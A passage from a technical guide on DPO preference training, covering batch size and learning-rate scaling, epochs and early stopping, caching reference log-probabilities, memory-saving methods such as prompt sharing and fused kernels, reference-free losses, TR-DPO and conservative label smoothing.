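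Yuan and colleagues mention β-DPO, which adjusts β according to the quality of the data. Its batch-level version sets β from the average margin in the batch. Two micro-batches with average margins of 2 and 10 therefore get different values of β, whereas a single batch containing both would use one value based on an average of 6. The prompt-level scale that Khorasani and colleagues use avoids this problem because it is fixed before the policy starts training.

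Rounding can also cause small differences. If the program keeps the running total of gradients in bfloat16, each addition can introduce an error of up to about 0.4% of the total. Keeping the total in float32 makes the error negligible.

### Fewer updates, with less noise in each

The pairs in a batch are a sample of the dataset, so their mean gradient differs by chance from the mean over the whole dataset. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so going from 32 to 128 pairs halves it.

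In DPO, the useful size of a batch also shrinks during training, because pairs with large margins have little weight. Suppose that late in a run, 100 of the 128 pairs have a gradient weight of 0.02 and the other 28 have 0.5. A standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 16² / 7.04 ≈ 36, so the update is about as noisy as one based on 36 equally weighted pairs.

For a dataset of 60,000 pairs and a learning rate of 5e-7, the two batch sizes compare as follows.

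| | Batch of 32 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per epoch | 1,875 | 469 |
| Updates in a 10% warm-up | 188 | 47 |
| Relative noise in each gradient | 1 | 0.5 |
| Peak learning rate × updates | 0.00094 | 0.00023 |

The last row shows why batch size and learning rate are linked. At the same learning rate, the run with the larger batch makes only a quarter as many weight updates, though these point more consistently in a useful direction, which partly makes up for the difference.

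Suppose that, for one weight, the average gradient over the dataset is 1 and the standard deviation between pairs is 20. The noise is 20/√32 ≈ 3.5 for a batch of 32, and about 1.8 for a batch of 128. AdamW divides the gradient by its typical size, which is √(1² + 3.5²) ≈ 3.7 for the small batch and about 2.0 for the large one. The useful part of each step is about 0.27 times the learning rate with the small batch and 0.49 times with the large one. Over an epoch, this adds up to 510 times the learning rate for the small batch, which gets 1,875 updates, but only 231 times for the large batch, which gets 469.

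The larger batch would need a learning rate about 2.2 times as high to cover the same distance in one epoch. The common rule of scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size gives a similar factor of 2. If the gradients had almost no noise, the factor would be nearer 4.

### The case for small batches

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues argue in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* that most practitioners should use small batches and avoid gradient accumulation. They trained a 30-million-parameter model with batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences, tuning the learning rate and the optimiser's decay rates at each size. All four optimisers they tried did best at the smallest batch size. Training with small batches was also less sensitive to a badly chosen learning rate. They suggest this is because large batches need large steps, and the gradient predicts the loss poorly far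 from the current weights.

They also found that the best learning rate grows more slowly than the square-root rule predicts. When the batch grows from 1 to 1,024, the rule multiplies the learning rate by 32, but multiplying it by about 3 worked better. If that trend were steady, raising the batch size from 32 to 128 would need only a 25% increase in learning rate. The table applies three rules to a DPO run that worked at 5e-7 with a batch of 32 pairs, again for 60,000 pairs.

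| Rule | Learning rate at batch 128 | Peak learning rate × updates |
|---|---|---|
| Trend found by Marek and colleagues | 6.2e-7 | 0.00029 |
| Square root | 1e-6 | 0.00047 |
| Proportional to batch size | 2e-6 | 0.00094 |

The highest of these is more than three times the lowest, so changing the batch size calls for a new learning rate search. Anyone who copies a published learning rate without a search should also copy its global batch size, using gradient accumulation to reach it.

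Earlier failures with small batches, according to Marek and colleagues, often came from leaving one of Adam's settings unchanged. This is the decay rate β₂ (unrelated to DPO's β), which controls how long past squared gradients count. They recommend keeping this period constant in tokens, which for a change in batch size from B to B* means

new β₂ = β₂^(B*/B)

For example, a β₂ of 0.95 at a batch size of 16 becomes about 0.997 at a batch size of 1. In DPO, a common default of 0.999 takes about 690 updates to halve the influence of a past gradient, more than the 469 updates in the whole example run. Geng and colleagues used 0.95 with batches of 32, which halves that influence in about 14 updates, or 430 pairs. Covering the same number of pairs with batches of 128 would require a β₂ of about 0.81.

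The advice against accumulation applies most directly to training on a single GPU, where accumulation also uses memory to store the running total of gradients. Marek and colleagues estimate that a single device can run efficiently with as little as a few thousand tokens per batch, which is a handful of ordinary preference pairs. The exception is when several GPUs each hold a copy of the model and the connection between them is slow, because accumulation reduces how often they exchange gradients.

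Their experiments cover pretraining and SFT, not preference training. The largest model they pretrained had 1.3 billion parameters. The largest they used for SFT was Gemma 3 4B, which they trained on mathematics problems to compare batch sizes of 16 and 1.

The results may not carry over fully to DPO, for two reasons. First, a batch of one SFT sequence contains hundreds of tokens to predict, but a batch of one DPO pair contains a single comparison, which may be mislabelled. Second, Marek and colleagues think small batches work well because language model training usually stops far from convergence. They note that larger batches may help closer to convergence, where the average gradient is small compared with the noise. DPO may reach that stage sooner because it can fit many of its pairs within one epoch.

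Very small batches also need lower learning rates, so more weight updates are lost to bfloat16 rounding. Such batches should only be used with float32 master weights or a method such as stochastic rounding.

### Which batch sizes do DPO recipes use?

Most published recipes use between 32 and 128 pairs. The number of updates varies much more, because the datasets differ in size as well.

| Recipe | Pairs | Batch size | Updates per epoch |
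|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, dialogue | 170,000 | 64 | 2,656 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 271,409 | 128 | 2,120 |
| *Olmo 3*, 7B Think | 150,000 | 128 | 1,172 |
| *Olmo 3*, 32B Think | 200,000 | 128 | 1,563 |
| *Olmo 3*, 7B Instruct | 260,000 | 128 | 2,031 |
| Geng and colleagues, smallest set | 100,000 | 32 | 3,125 |
| Geng and colleagues, largest set | 264,806 | 32 | 8,275 |

No published DPO experiment seems to vary only the batch size, let alone tune the learning rate at each size. Mahadik and colleagues kept the batch size at 128 in all 142 runs of their grid. *Olmo 3* swept the learning rate and the number of pairs, and kept everything else fixed.

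Two recipes that start from the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint come closest to a comparison of batch sizes. Geng and colleagues used batches of 32 and matched the average score of the released Tülu 3 DPO model, which was trained with batches of 128. Both sizes can therefore give good results, but this doesn't show which is better, because the recipes also used different responses. Geng and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, β and dataset size for their own data, then picked the best of several random seeds.

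The usual range therefore rests mostly on convention. Roitman calls 32 to 128 optimal on the basis of "empirical evidence" but cites no study. Roitman says batches below 32 make the policy swing between goals such as helpfulness and safety, while those above 128 add communication overhead for little benefit. Both effects are plausible, but the exact limits are not established, and Roitman's own sample program uses a batch of 16. The Tülu 3 developers justify the batch size for their 70-billion-parameter model by pointing to common practice in SFT, where larger models usually get larger batches.

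A batch of 64 or 128 is still a sensible starting point, because most published learning rates come from runs of that size.

### One epoch or several?

Most recent DPO recipes make one pass through the data, although the first OLMo recipe made three. The early Tülu 3 experiments compared different numbers of passes directly, using the length-normalised loss, UltraFeedback and batches of 32. The SFT checkpoint scored 55.7 on the benchmark average.

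| Learning rate | β | Epochs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5e-7 | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |
| 5e-7 | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| 1e-7 | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| 5e-7 | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| 5e-7 | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| 5e-7 | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |

The first two rows differ only in the number of epochs, and the three-epoch run scored 3.9 points lower. But tripling the epochs also triples the number of updates, so the policy can move much further from the reference model. In the third row, three epochs at a fifth of the learning rate slightly beat the SFT checkpoint, which suggests that this distance matters more than repeating the data. Raising β, which also limits how far the policy moves, recovered most of the lost points. Each result comes from a single run, and the differences are fairly small except for the collapse at β = 2.

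Repeating the data can still do harm of its own. By the second epoch, the policy has already learned many pairs, so their weights in the gradient are small and training concentrates on the pairs it failed to learn in the first. Some of these are difficult but useful. Others are mislabelled, and the policy can fit them only by memorising them.

If the training loss falls suddenly at the start of the second epoch but the loss on held-out pairs does not, that is a sign of memorisation. Roitman recommends a single epoch because DPO overfits quickly. This is a good default for a large dataset, but a developer with only a few thousand pairs could try a second epoch at a lower learning rate.

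### How many pairs, and when to stop

Training can go on too long even within one epoch. According to *Olmo 3*, performance rises up to a point that depends on the task, after which more training hurts. A model might therefore peak in mathematics while still improving at chat. For this reason, the final Olmo 3 recipes use different numbers of pairs, from 150,000 for the smaller reasoning model to 260,000 for the Instruct model.

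Geng and colleagues tested 100,000, 150,000, 200,000 and 264,806 pairs, and found that training on a subset typically worked slightly better than training on the full set. They always trained for one epoch, so a smaller subset also meant fewer updates and a learning rate that decayed earlier. The full set might have done as well with a lower learning rate, so the extra pairs were not necessarily bad.

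The most extreme example of training for too long comes from a different loss. *GroupDPO* (2026) trains on groups of responses to the same prompt instead of pairs, and compares an earlier checkpoint from each run with the final one. The table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks for one version of the method, with groups of eight responses and a 7B Olmo 3 SFT model.

| SFT term in the loss | β | Earlier checkpoint | Score at that checkpoint | Score at step 1,139 |
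|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 200 | 38.2 | 0.0 |
| Yes | 2 | 500 | 50.6 | 46.5 |
| Yes | 5 | 600 | 50.7 | 47.3 |
| Yes | 10 | 600 | 51.2 | 50.4 |
| Yes | 15 | 1,100 | 51.1 | 49.6 |

Without an SFT term, the model lost all its ability on these benchmarks between steps 200 and 1,139. With the term, scores fell much less, and they fell least at the two highest values of β. The two checkpoints in the last row are only 39 steps apart but differ by about 1.4 points, which gives an idea of the noise. The differences of 3 or 4 points at the lower values of β are more convincing, though they may be somewhat exaggerated if the earlier checkpoints were chosen for their high scores.

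More data can help when it adds new prompts. Tülu 3 reports that scores rose with the number of unique prompts. It also enlarged UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and 383,000 by forming more pairs from the same prompts and responses. The average score hardly changed between the smallest and largest sets, and scores on a few benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, fell slightly. In one epoch over the largest set, the policy sees each prompt about six times, which is somewhat like training for several epochs.

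One way to stop early is to save checkpoints during a full run and pick the one with the best benchmark scores, since the loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide to the quality of answers. This takes less compute than the alternative, but the learning rate is still high at a checkpoint from the middle of the run. The other way is to train separate runs on smaller subsets, decaying the learning rate to zero in each. The four sizes that Geng and colleagues tried add up to about 715,000 pairs, or 2.7 times the compute of one full run.

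A reasonable compromise is to train once on the full set and save a checkpoint about every tenth of the way. If a middle checkpoint clearly beats the final one, the developer can train again on the number of pairs that checkpoint had seen, with the learning rate decaying fully over the shorter run, and keep whichever model scores better on benchmarks that were not used to pick the checkpoint.

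## When should reference log-probabilities be computed in advance?

Removing the reference model, like using gradient accumulation, helps when GPU memory is limited. A program can run the reference model over the whole dataset before training starts, cache its log-probabilities and then delete its weights from memory. This is worth doing when training needs the space those weights take up, or when the policy will see the same pairs more than once, over several epochs or in several runs.

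### Two numbers per pair

The reference model never changes, so its log-probability for a given response stays the same throughout training. In Lambert's code for the DPO loss, the reference model contributes only the difference between its log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, so storing that one number per pair would be enough to compute the loss. Storing both log-probabilities lets the program record the chosen and rejected rewards separately.

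A program can build and use the cache as follows.

1. Fix the SFT checkpoint, the maximum length and the chat template, which adds the markers that separate turns in a conversation. Convert every pair to tokens.
2. Load the checkpoint with dropout off and run it on both responses of every pair, without keeping intermediate results for a backward pass.
3. Add up the log-probabilities of each response's tokens, leaving out the prompt and any padding. Save the two sums in float32 alongside the pair.
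4. Delete the reference model from GPU memory.
5. During training, load the two stored numbers with each pair, run only the policy, and combine the four numbers in the loss as usual.

TRL does this when the user turns on one option:

```python
DPOConfig(
    precompute_ref_log_probs=True,
    precompute_ref_batch_size=32,
    logging_first_step=True,
)
```

The second line sets the batch size for the reference pass, which can be larger than the training batch size because this pass needs no gradients. The third line helps with a check described below. Ai2's trainer always builds a cache first, so no training losses appear until the reference pass has finished.

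### How much memory a cache saves

An 8-billion-parameter reference model in bfloat16 takes 8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB. For 258,622 pairs, roughly the size of the Dolci dataset, the cache takes

258,622 pairs × 2 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 2.1 MB

The cache is therefore almost 8,000 times smaller than the model it replaces. Storing a value for every token would take only about 620 MB if the responses averaged 300 tokens.

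How much the saving matters depends on what else is in memory. The table leaves out the intermediate results of the forward pass, and its LoRA figures are based on an assumed 84 million trainable parameters.

| Training method, 8B model | Policy and optimiser | Separate reference model | Reference share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training with float32 master weights | 128 GB | 16 GB | 11% |
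| Full training in bfloat16 only | 64 GB | 16 GB | 20% |
| LoRA | 17 GB | 16 GB | 48% |

In full training with master weights, the optimiser takes more memory than the reference model, so removing the reference model helps only a little. The saving is 2 GB per GPU if eight GPUs share the weights evenly, or 16 GB per GPU if each holds a complete copy. In the table, the reference model takes its largest share of memory under LoRA, but LoRA can usually do without a second copy anyway.

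### How much computing time it saves

A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass about 4. Each epoch therefore takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token for the policy, which runs both passes, and about 2 for the reference model, which runs only the forward pass.

| Epochs | Without a cache | With a cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 14 |
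| 3 | 24 | 20 |

A single epoch takes the same amount of computation with or without the cache. Over three epochs, the cache saves 4 units out of 24, or 17%, and the saving can never exceed 25%. The percentage is smaller with gradient checkpointing, which TRL uses by default. Checkpointing saves memory by discarding most intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass, which adds 2 units per epoch. Three epochs then take 30 units without the cache and 26 with it.

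Since most recent recipes use one epoch, the larger saving comes from reusing the cache between runs. The learning rate and β don't affect the reference model, so a search over nine combinations of them needs only one cache. Nine one-epoch runs take 72 units without a cache and 2 + 9 × 6 = 56 with one, which is 22% less. But caching can waste time on a single trial that stops early. A run that stops after 30% of an epoch takes 2.4 units without a cache, or 3.8 if the program computes the reference log-probabilities for the whole dataset first.

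These calculations include only arithmetic, but a cache can also make a one-epoch run faster if it frees enough memory for larger micro-batches, which often use a GPU more efficiently.

### Separate passes for chosen and rejected responses

The Tülu 3 developers found it useful to cache the reference log-probabilities when running DPO on their 70-billion-parameter model, and to run the policy on the chosen and rejected responses in separate forward passes. At that size, the reference weights take 140 GB in bfloat16, or 17.5 GB on each of eight GPUs. The usual method puts the chosen and rejected responses in one batch, which doubles the number of sequences the GPU processes at once. In tests with Llama 3.1 on eight H100 GPUs, the two changes reduced peak memory and left the training losses nearly identical.

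Separate passes for the chosen and rejected responses reduce temporary memory, which the program needs only while it works on a particular layer or on the output scores. The temporary arrays then cover one response at a time, even in the backward pass, which can finish with one response before starting on the other. Separate passes don't reduce the part of peak memory that holds intermediate results for the backward pass, because the program has to keep the chosen response's results while it processes the rejected one.

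Separate passes can also cut padding. Stacking a pair of sequences with 300 and 500 tokens means padding the shorter one to 500, for a total of 1,000 positions. Processing the two sequences separately takes only 800.

The table gives rough estimates for an 8B Llama model with one pair of 2,048-token sequences and gradient checkpointing. The last column shows another method from *GroupDPO* that processes each response completely before starting the next.

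| | Stacked | Separate forward passes | One response at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved inputs to the layers | 1.1 GB | 1.1 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Saved log-probabilities over the vocabulary | 2.1 GB | 2.1 GB | 1.05 GB |
| Each temporary array of the same kind | 2.1 GB | 1.05 GB | 1.05 GB |
| Policy computation per epoch | 8 units | 8 units | 10 units |

*GroupDPO* uses the fact that the two responses affect each other's gradients only through the weight σ(−βh). The program first runs the policy on both responses, without saving intermediate results, to compute h and the weight. It then treats the weight as a constant and computes the gradient for each response separately. For the pair in the first worked example, with β = 0.1 and h = 8, the coefficient is 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.031. The program runs a forward and backward pass on −0.031 × log π(y⁺ | x), frees the memory, and does the same with +0.031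 × log π(y⁻ | x). The sum of the two gradients is exactly the DPO gradient.

The researchers developed the one-at-a-time method for groups of up to 16 responses to the same prompt. They compared it with two alternatives by training a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on one H100. Processing a whole group together used more memory as the group grew, and the GPU often ran out. Splitting a group of 16 into all its chosen–rejected pairs kept memory steady but produced 64 pairs, so the model had to process 128 responses instead of 16. The one-at-a-time method kept memory nearly constant and was much faster than splitting, though its extra forward pass made it somewhat slower than processing the group together. Ordinary pairs have only two responses to hold in memory, so the method is mainly useful for them when a single pair is too long to fit.

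### What makes a cache wrong

Cached reference log-probabilities are valid only for the same model and exactly the same tokens, so several ordinary changes can invalidate them. Fireworks AI, which hosts model training, tells users to keep the base model, tokenizer and rendering (the conversion of a conversation into text) consistent with the cache.

| Change after caching | Effect |
|---|---|
| New SFT checkpoint | The stored values describe a different model |
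| New chat template or system message | The model reads a different context, so every response token can have a different probability |
| New maximum length | The stored sum and the policy's sum cover different numbers of tokens |
| Filtered or reordered data | A pair can get another pair's values |
| Dropout on during the reference pass | The stored values contain random errors |

Changing the maximum length after caching can cause very large errors. Suppose a chosen response has 1,200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.2 each, after a prompt of 200 tokens. With TRL's default limit of 1,024 tokens, the cache covers only the first 824 tokens of the response and stores a total log-probability of −989. If the developer then trains with a limit of 2,048, the policy's initial total is −1,440. Assuming the rejected response fits within the original limit, the pair starts with h = −451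 instead of 0. With β = 0.1, its loss is about 45, and its gradient weight stays close to 1 throughout the run. If the long response is the rejected one, h starts at +451, the weight is practically zero and the policy learns nothing from the pair.

Cached log-probabilities also depend on which end of an overlong sequence the program cuts off. Hugging Face is removing TRL's option to keep the end, so a cache built with that option won't match a later run that keeps the beginning.

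Shuffling during training does no harm if the stored values move with their pairs. But looking up values by position can match them to the wrong pairs. Fireworks AI's example code uses this kind of lookup, numbering the pairs in the order it reads them. If a developer deletes a row after building such a cache, every later pair gets its neighbour's values. The code also skips a pair when either the chosen or rejected side is too long, so changing the length limit can change the numbering.

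A simple safeguard is to store a hash of each pair's tokens with its two reference log-probabilities, then recompute the hash and compare it when loading the pair. This catches changes to the template, tokenizer, length limit or order. The same file should include the reference checkpoint's name and a hash of its weights, because the token hash doesn't change if the reference model does.

### Checking the first batch

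The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so the first batch must have a margin near 0 and a loss near 0.693. TRL normally reports the average loss over ten updates, which can already be below 0.693 even when the run is working correctly. Setting `logging_first_step=True` gives the loss for the first batch alone.

The average margin can miss errors because those in opposite directions cancel. If half the pairs have h = 20 and half have h = −20, the average margin is 0. But with β = 0.1, the losses are 0.127 and 2.127, so the average loss is 1.127. Smaller errors are harder to notice, as margins of 2 and −2 give an average loss of 0.698.

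It is therefore better to compare individual values as well. A developer can run the starting policy on about a hundred pairs from the beginning, middle and end of the dataset, then compare the results with the stored values, separately for the chosen and rejected responses. Differences of a few tenths on long responses may be due to rounding, since a different batch size can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers. A difference of 10 almost certainly means that the model or the tokens have changed.

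When an interrupted run resumes, the loss should continue from about where it stopped, because the policy has already moved. If it jumps back to 0.693, the program has probably rebuilt the cache from the partly trained policy. The starting values also differ when a developer deliberately uses another model as the reference. In that case, the stored log-probabilities should be compared with those from a fresh run of that model.

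### Documented restrictions

Hugging Face's manual lists three features that don't work with TRL's cache. The first is streaming datasets, which the program reads piece by piece without knowing their length. The second is periodic updates to the reference model, which would make the stored values out of date. The third is the loss from Liger Kernel, a library of faster GPU routines. The manual doesn't explain why, but it is probably because the Liger loss calculates the reference log-probabilities itself.

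These restrictions are deliberate, so they are less dangerous than a cache that loads normally but contains the wrong values. Fireworks AI's documentation describes one way this could happen. Its DPO recipe ignores any tool definitions in the data (descriptions of functions the model can call). If a developer computed the reference log-probabilities elsewhere with those definitions in the prompt, that prompt would differ from the one used to train the policy.

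### Other ways to save memory or time

The next table compares caching with the main alternatives. Some of them can be combined.

| Method | GPU memory | Speed | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference cache | Removes the reference weights during training | Saves time when pairs repeat | Model and data must stay fixed |
| Switching off the LoRA adapter | Needs no second copy | Reference pass in every epoch | Only works with LoRA |
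| Sharding the reference model across GPUs | 2 GB per GPU for an 8B model on eight GPUs | Adds communication | Needs several GPUs |
| Offloading the reference model to CPU memory | Leaves little of the reference model on the GPU | Adds transfers | Can be slow with small micro-batches |
| Sharing the prompt between responses | Small saving | 1.07 to 1.57 times as fast in published tests | Needs a special attention mask |
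| Fused loss kernel | Avoids storing all the output scores | Often faster | Rules out the cache in TRL |
| Loss without a reference model | Needs no reference weights | No reference pass | Changes what the model learns |

Turning off the adapter, the small matrices that LoRA adds, restores the original model, so the program can compute the reference values without a second copy. Fireworks AI normally shares the frozen model in this way for LoRA, but uses a separate reference trainer for full training. If SFT also used LoRA, turning off that adapter gives the model from before SFT, which is the wrong reference. The developer can avoid this by merging the SFT adapter into the main weights before DPO starts, and the first-batch check will usually reveal the mistake.

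A cache can still save time with LoRA. The backward pass doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights, so it takes about 2 units of compute instead of 4. The reference pass then makes up a third of the total, and over three epochs a cache reduces the compute from 18 units to 14.

Sharding divides the reference weights among the GPUs, which exchange each layer's weights as they reach it. Offloading keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and copies them to the GPU for each pass. At 50 GB per second, copying 16 GB takes about a third of a second. These copies would add about three hours to a run with 2,120 updates and 16 accumulation steps per update, unless they overlap with other work. Copying the weights once per update and then running the reference model on all 16 micro-batches would reduce this to about 11 minutes.

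Another option is to run the reference model on different hardware. The example in *preference tuning*, a guide from the cloud computing company Anyscale, runs four copies of the reference model on A10G GPUs, which are cheaper and have less memory than those normally used for training. These copies compute the reference log-probabilities while the policy trains. Like caching, this keeps the reference weights off the training GPUs, but training can start before all the log-probabilities have been computed.

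#### Sharing the prompt

The chosen and rejected responses share a prompt, but a standard program processes it twice. In *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, Wang and Hegde (2024) process it once by putting the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response into one sequence. An attention mask prevents tokens in the rejected response from using tokens in the chosen one. The program also numbers the rejected response's positions as if it came straight after the prompt. Each response then gets the same log-probability as it would if processed separately.

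If the prompt has p tokens and each response has c, the total number of tokens falls from 2(p + c) to p + 2c. When the prompt and responses are equally long, this is a quarter fewer tokens, so training could be up to 1.33 times as fast. As prompts get longer relative to responses, the maximum speedup approaches a factor of 2.

The method needs FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that accepts custom masks but is slower than the more specialised FlashAttention-3. Wang and Hegde compared the two on eight H100s. They also tested sequence packing, which places several short examples in one long sequence to fill the GPU. The token-count column below gives the formula's result for each dataset's median ratio of prompt length to response length.

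| Dataset | Prompt ÷ response length | Speed-up by token count | Measured, no packing | Measured, both packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.42 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Capybara (multi-turn chat) | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 2.15 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 3.91 | 1.66 | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Tulu-HelpSteer (chat) | 6.34 | 1.76 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
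| Reddit summaries | 11.14 | 1.85 | 1.12 | 1.35 |

Without packing, prompt sharing gave only a small gain on the Anthropic dialogues and Reddit summaries, although their prompts are much longer than their responses. The examples are short overall, so fixed overhead such as reading the weights takes up more of the time. Packing reduces that share, and on short examples it helps more than prompt sharing does. For the Anthropic dialogues, packing alone raised the speed from 33.7 to 109.8 pairs per second, and adding prompt sharing raised it to 155.0. Packing is therefore the better option to try first when examples are short.

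Prompt sharing also works for the reference pass, so it combines well with a cache. But it requires both responses to be in the same forward pass, so they can't be processed separately to save memory.

#### Fused loss kernels

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the model's scores for every possible token at every position as one of the largest arrays that training holds in memory. With TRL's default of eight pairs per GPU and 1,024 tokens per sequence, a vocabulary of about 128,000 gives

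16 sequences × 1,024 positions × 128,000 scores × 4 bytes ≈ 8.4 GB

for a single float32 copy. A fused kernel combines the output layer and the loss in one routine that works through the scores in pieces, so it never stores the whole array. Hugging Face says that Liger Kernel can increase training speed on several GPUs by 20% and reduce memory use by 60%. These figures are for language model training in general, and the saving in a DPO run will depend on the vocabulary, the batch and the model.

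In TRL, developers can use either the Liger loss or the cache, but not both. If eight GPUs share an 8B reference model, the cache saves 2 GB on each, much less than the 8.4 GB array. With one pair per GPU, the array takes only about 1 GB, so the cache saves more. The cache also saves more than one copy of the array at the default batch size if each GPU holds a full copy of the reference model. Ai2's trainer supports Liger kernels alongside its cache, which suggests that the restriction comes at least partly from TRL's design.

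### Training without a reference model

Some preference losses use only the policy's probabilities, so they need no reference weights or cache, and they reduce computation from 8 units per epoch to 6. But they also lack the term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Yuan and colleagues compared two such losses, SimPO and CPO, with ordinary DPO and with TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. Each entry gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard. "Base" models first went through SFT on public chat data, while "Instruct" models were already trained for chat.

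| Model | DPO | TR-DPO | SimPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 22.6 / 7.9 | 24.9 / 9.5 | 27.3 / 11.2 | 13.1 / 6.4 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 35.1 / 15.4 | 36.5 / 18.2 | 38.4 / 20.5 | 34.9 / 21.0 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 24.3 / 23.0 | 31.8 / 31.0 | 30.7 / 30.1 | 22.3 / 12.2 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.9 / 31.5 | 46.7 / 32.5 | 46.0 / 32.1 | 38.1 / 30.0 |

SimPO beat DPO in all eight comparisons, while CPO did worse than DPO in seven, so removing the reference model does not clearly help or hurt in itself. SimPO also uses length normalisation and a target margin, which could explain much of its advantage. Switching to SimPO to save memory therefore means adopting a different training method, with its own settings to tune.

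HyPO, a method proposed by Yuan and colleagues, changes DPO for pairs in which the reference model gives the rejected response a higher log-probability than the preferred one. For these pairs, it sets the reference model's log-probability difference to zero. The calculation uses the same two stored numbers as DPO, so it would work with an ordinary cache. In the Llama-3 tests, this change alone raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by an average of about 4.7 points over DPO. The first-batch check would need adjusting, because the affected pairs start with a negative margin and a loss above 0.693. Yuan and colleagues warn that HyPO may amplify wrong labels when the reference model ranked the responses correctly.

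### When the reference model changes during training

TR-DPO periodically moves the reference model towards the policy. In TRL's version, the default is to update it every 512 steps with

new reference = 0.6 × policy + 0.4 × old reference

This makes a one-time cache invalid after the first update, because the stored values describe the old reference model.

The pair with h = 8 and β = 0.1 has a gradient weight of 0.31. If the reference model became an exact copy of the policy, h would return to 0 and the weight to 0.5. With the default mixture, h would fall to about 3.2 and the weight would rise to about 0.42, provided the parameter changes are small enough for their effects to be roughly proportional. Either way, the pair regains some influence, and the policy can move further from the SFT checkpoint than a fixed reference model would allow.

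In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, TR-DPO beat DPO in all eight comparisons. Llama-3-8B Base gained the most, with 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.0 on Arena-Hard. Llama-3-8B Instruct gained 5.8 and 1.0 points, and the two Mistral models gained between 1.4 and 2.8 points on each benchmark.

TR-DPO also beat SimPO on both Llama models but lost to it on both Mistral models. The evidence supports trying an updated reference model, although it doesn't show why the method helps. Some of the gain could come from letting the policy move further. A lower β or a higher learning rate would also allow that, but the search covered only two values of each.

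The interval between reference model updates has to suit the length of the run. One epoch of UltraFeedback at 128 pairs per step takes about 480 steps, so with TRL's default interval of 512 steps the reference model would never change, and the run would be ordinary DPO.

The log-probabilities could still be cached in blocks. After each change to the reference model, the program would compute values for only the pairs it will use before the next change. With 128 pairs per update and a reference change every 512 updates, each block would contain 65,536 pairs. The blocks add up to one pass over the data, so they would take the same total computation as a normal one-epoch cache, and the reference weights could stay on disk between blocks. TRL doesn't support this, so developers would have to write it themselves.

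## What does label smoothing do to the DPO loss?

Preference data contain mistakes, for example when an annotator misreads an answer. Label smoothing adjusts the DPO loss to allow for such errors. Its two main versions, conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO), make the same assumption about errors, but cDPO weakens the push on every pair and rDPO strengthens it.

### Labels that flip at random

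The assumption is that each pair starts with the label that matches the annotator's real preference, and that chosen and rejected are then swapped at random with probability ε, the flip rate. ε must be below 0.5, because above that the labels would be wrong more often than right. With ε = 0.1, about 6,000 of 60,000 pairs have swapped labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this model to analyse both versions.

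DPO's Bradley–Terry model already allows for annotators sometimes preferring the response with the lower reward, but this becomes very rare when the difference in reward is large. A flip, by contrast, is equally likely however large the difference is.

Plain DPO does not account for swapped labels. Its gradient weight σ(−βh) never reaches zero, so training keeps raising the margin h on every pair, including swapped ones. Suppose β = 0.1 and the policy has learned to give the better response a margin of 30 on a certain kind of pair. A correctly labelled pair of this kind has a weight of σ(−3) ≈ 0.05. A swapped one has h = −30 and a weight of σ(3) ≈ 0.95, which is about 20 times as large.

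The damage depends on whether the policy can distinguish the swapped pair from the others. If it treats ten pairs alike and one has a swapped label, the nine correct pairs increase the margin until βh reaches 2.2. At that point, the correct pairs' gradients, with a weight of 0.1 each, balance the swapped pair's gradient, with a weight of 0.9, and the margin stops growing. But if the policy can learn the swapped pair separately, for example by memorising its wording over several epochs, the other pairs no longer counteract its gradient, and the policy becomes increasingly certain of the wrong answer.

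### Conservative DPO

Write L(z) = −log σ(z), so the ordinary DPO loss is L(βh). Reversing the label changes the sign of h, so the loss on the reversed label is L(−βh). cDPO averages the two, using the probability that the given label is right:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) L(βh) + ε L(−βh)

Chowdhury and colleagues derive this from the flip model. The probability of the observed label is (1 − ε)σ(βh) + εσ(−βh), and the exact loss is its negative logarithm. The cDPO loss is an upper bound on the exact loss, so reducing it lowers that bound.

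However, the two losses weight pairs with suspicious labels very differently. At βh = −4, where the policy's implicit reward strongly favours the rejected response, the exact loss with ε = 0.1 has a gradient weight of about 0.12, compared with 0.98 for DPO and 0.88 for cDPO. Pairs whose labels look wrong therefore have little effect on training under the exact loss, but so would correctly labelled pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong.

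Since L(−z) = L(z) + z, the cDPO loss simplifies to

cDPO loss = L(βh) + εβh

The added term charges the policy for every increase in the margin. For the pair with h = 8 and β = 0.1, it raises the loss from 0.371 to 0.451. The gradient becomes

∇loss = −β · [σ(−βh) − ε] · [∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)]

so cDPO subtracts ε from the weight of every pair. The weight is zero when σ(−βh) = ε, which happens at

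βh = log((1 − ε)/ε)

With ε = 0.1, the target for βh is log 9 ≈ 2.20, or h ≈ 22 at β = 0.1. The implied probability that an annotator would pick the chosen response is then 90%, the same as the assumed probability that the label is right. Above this target the gradient weight is negative, so training reduces the margin.

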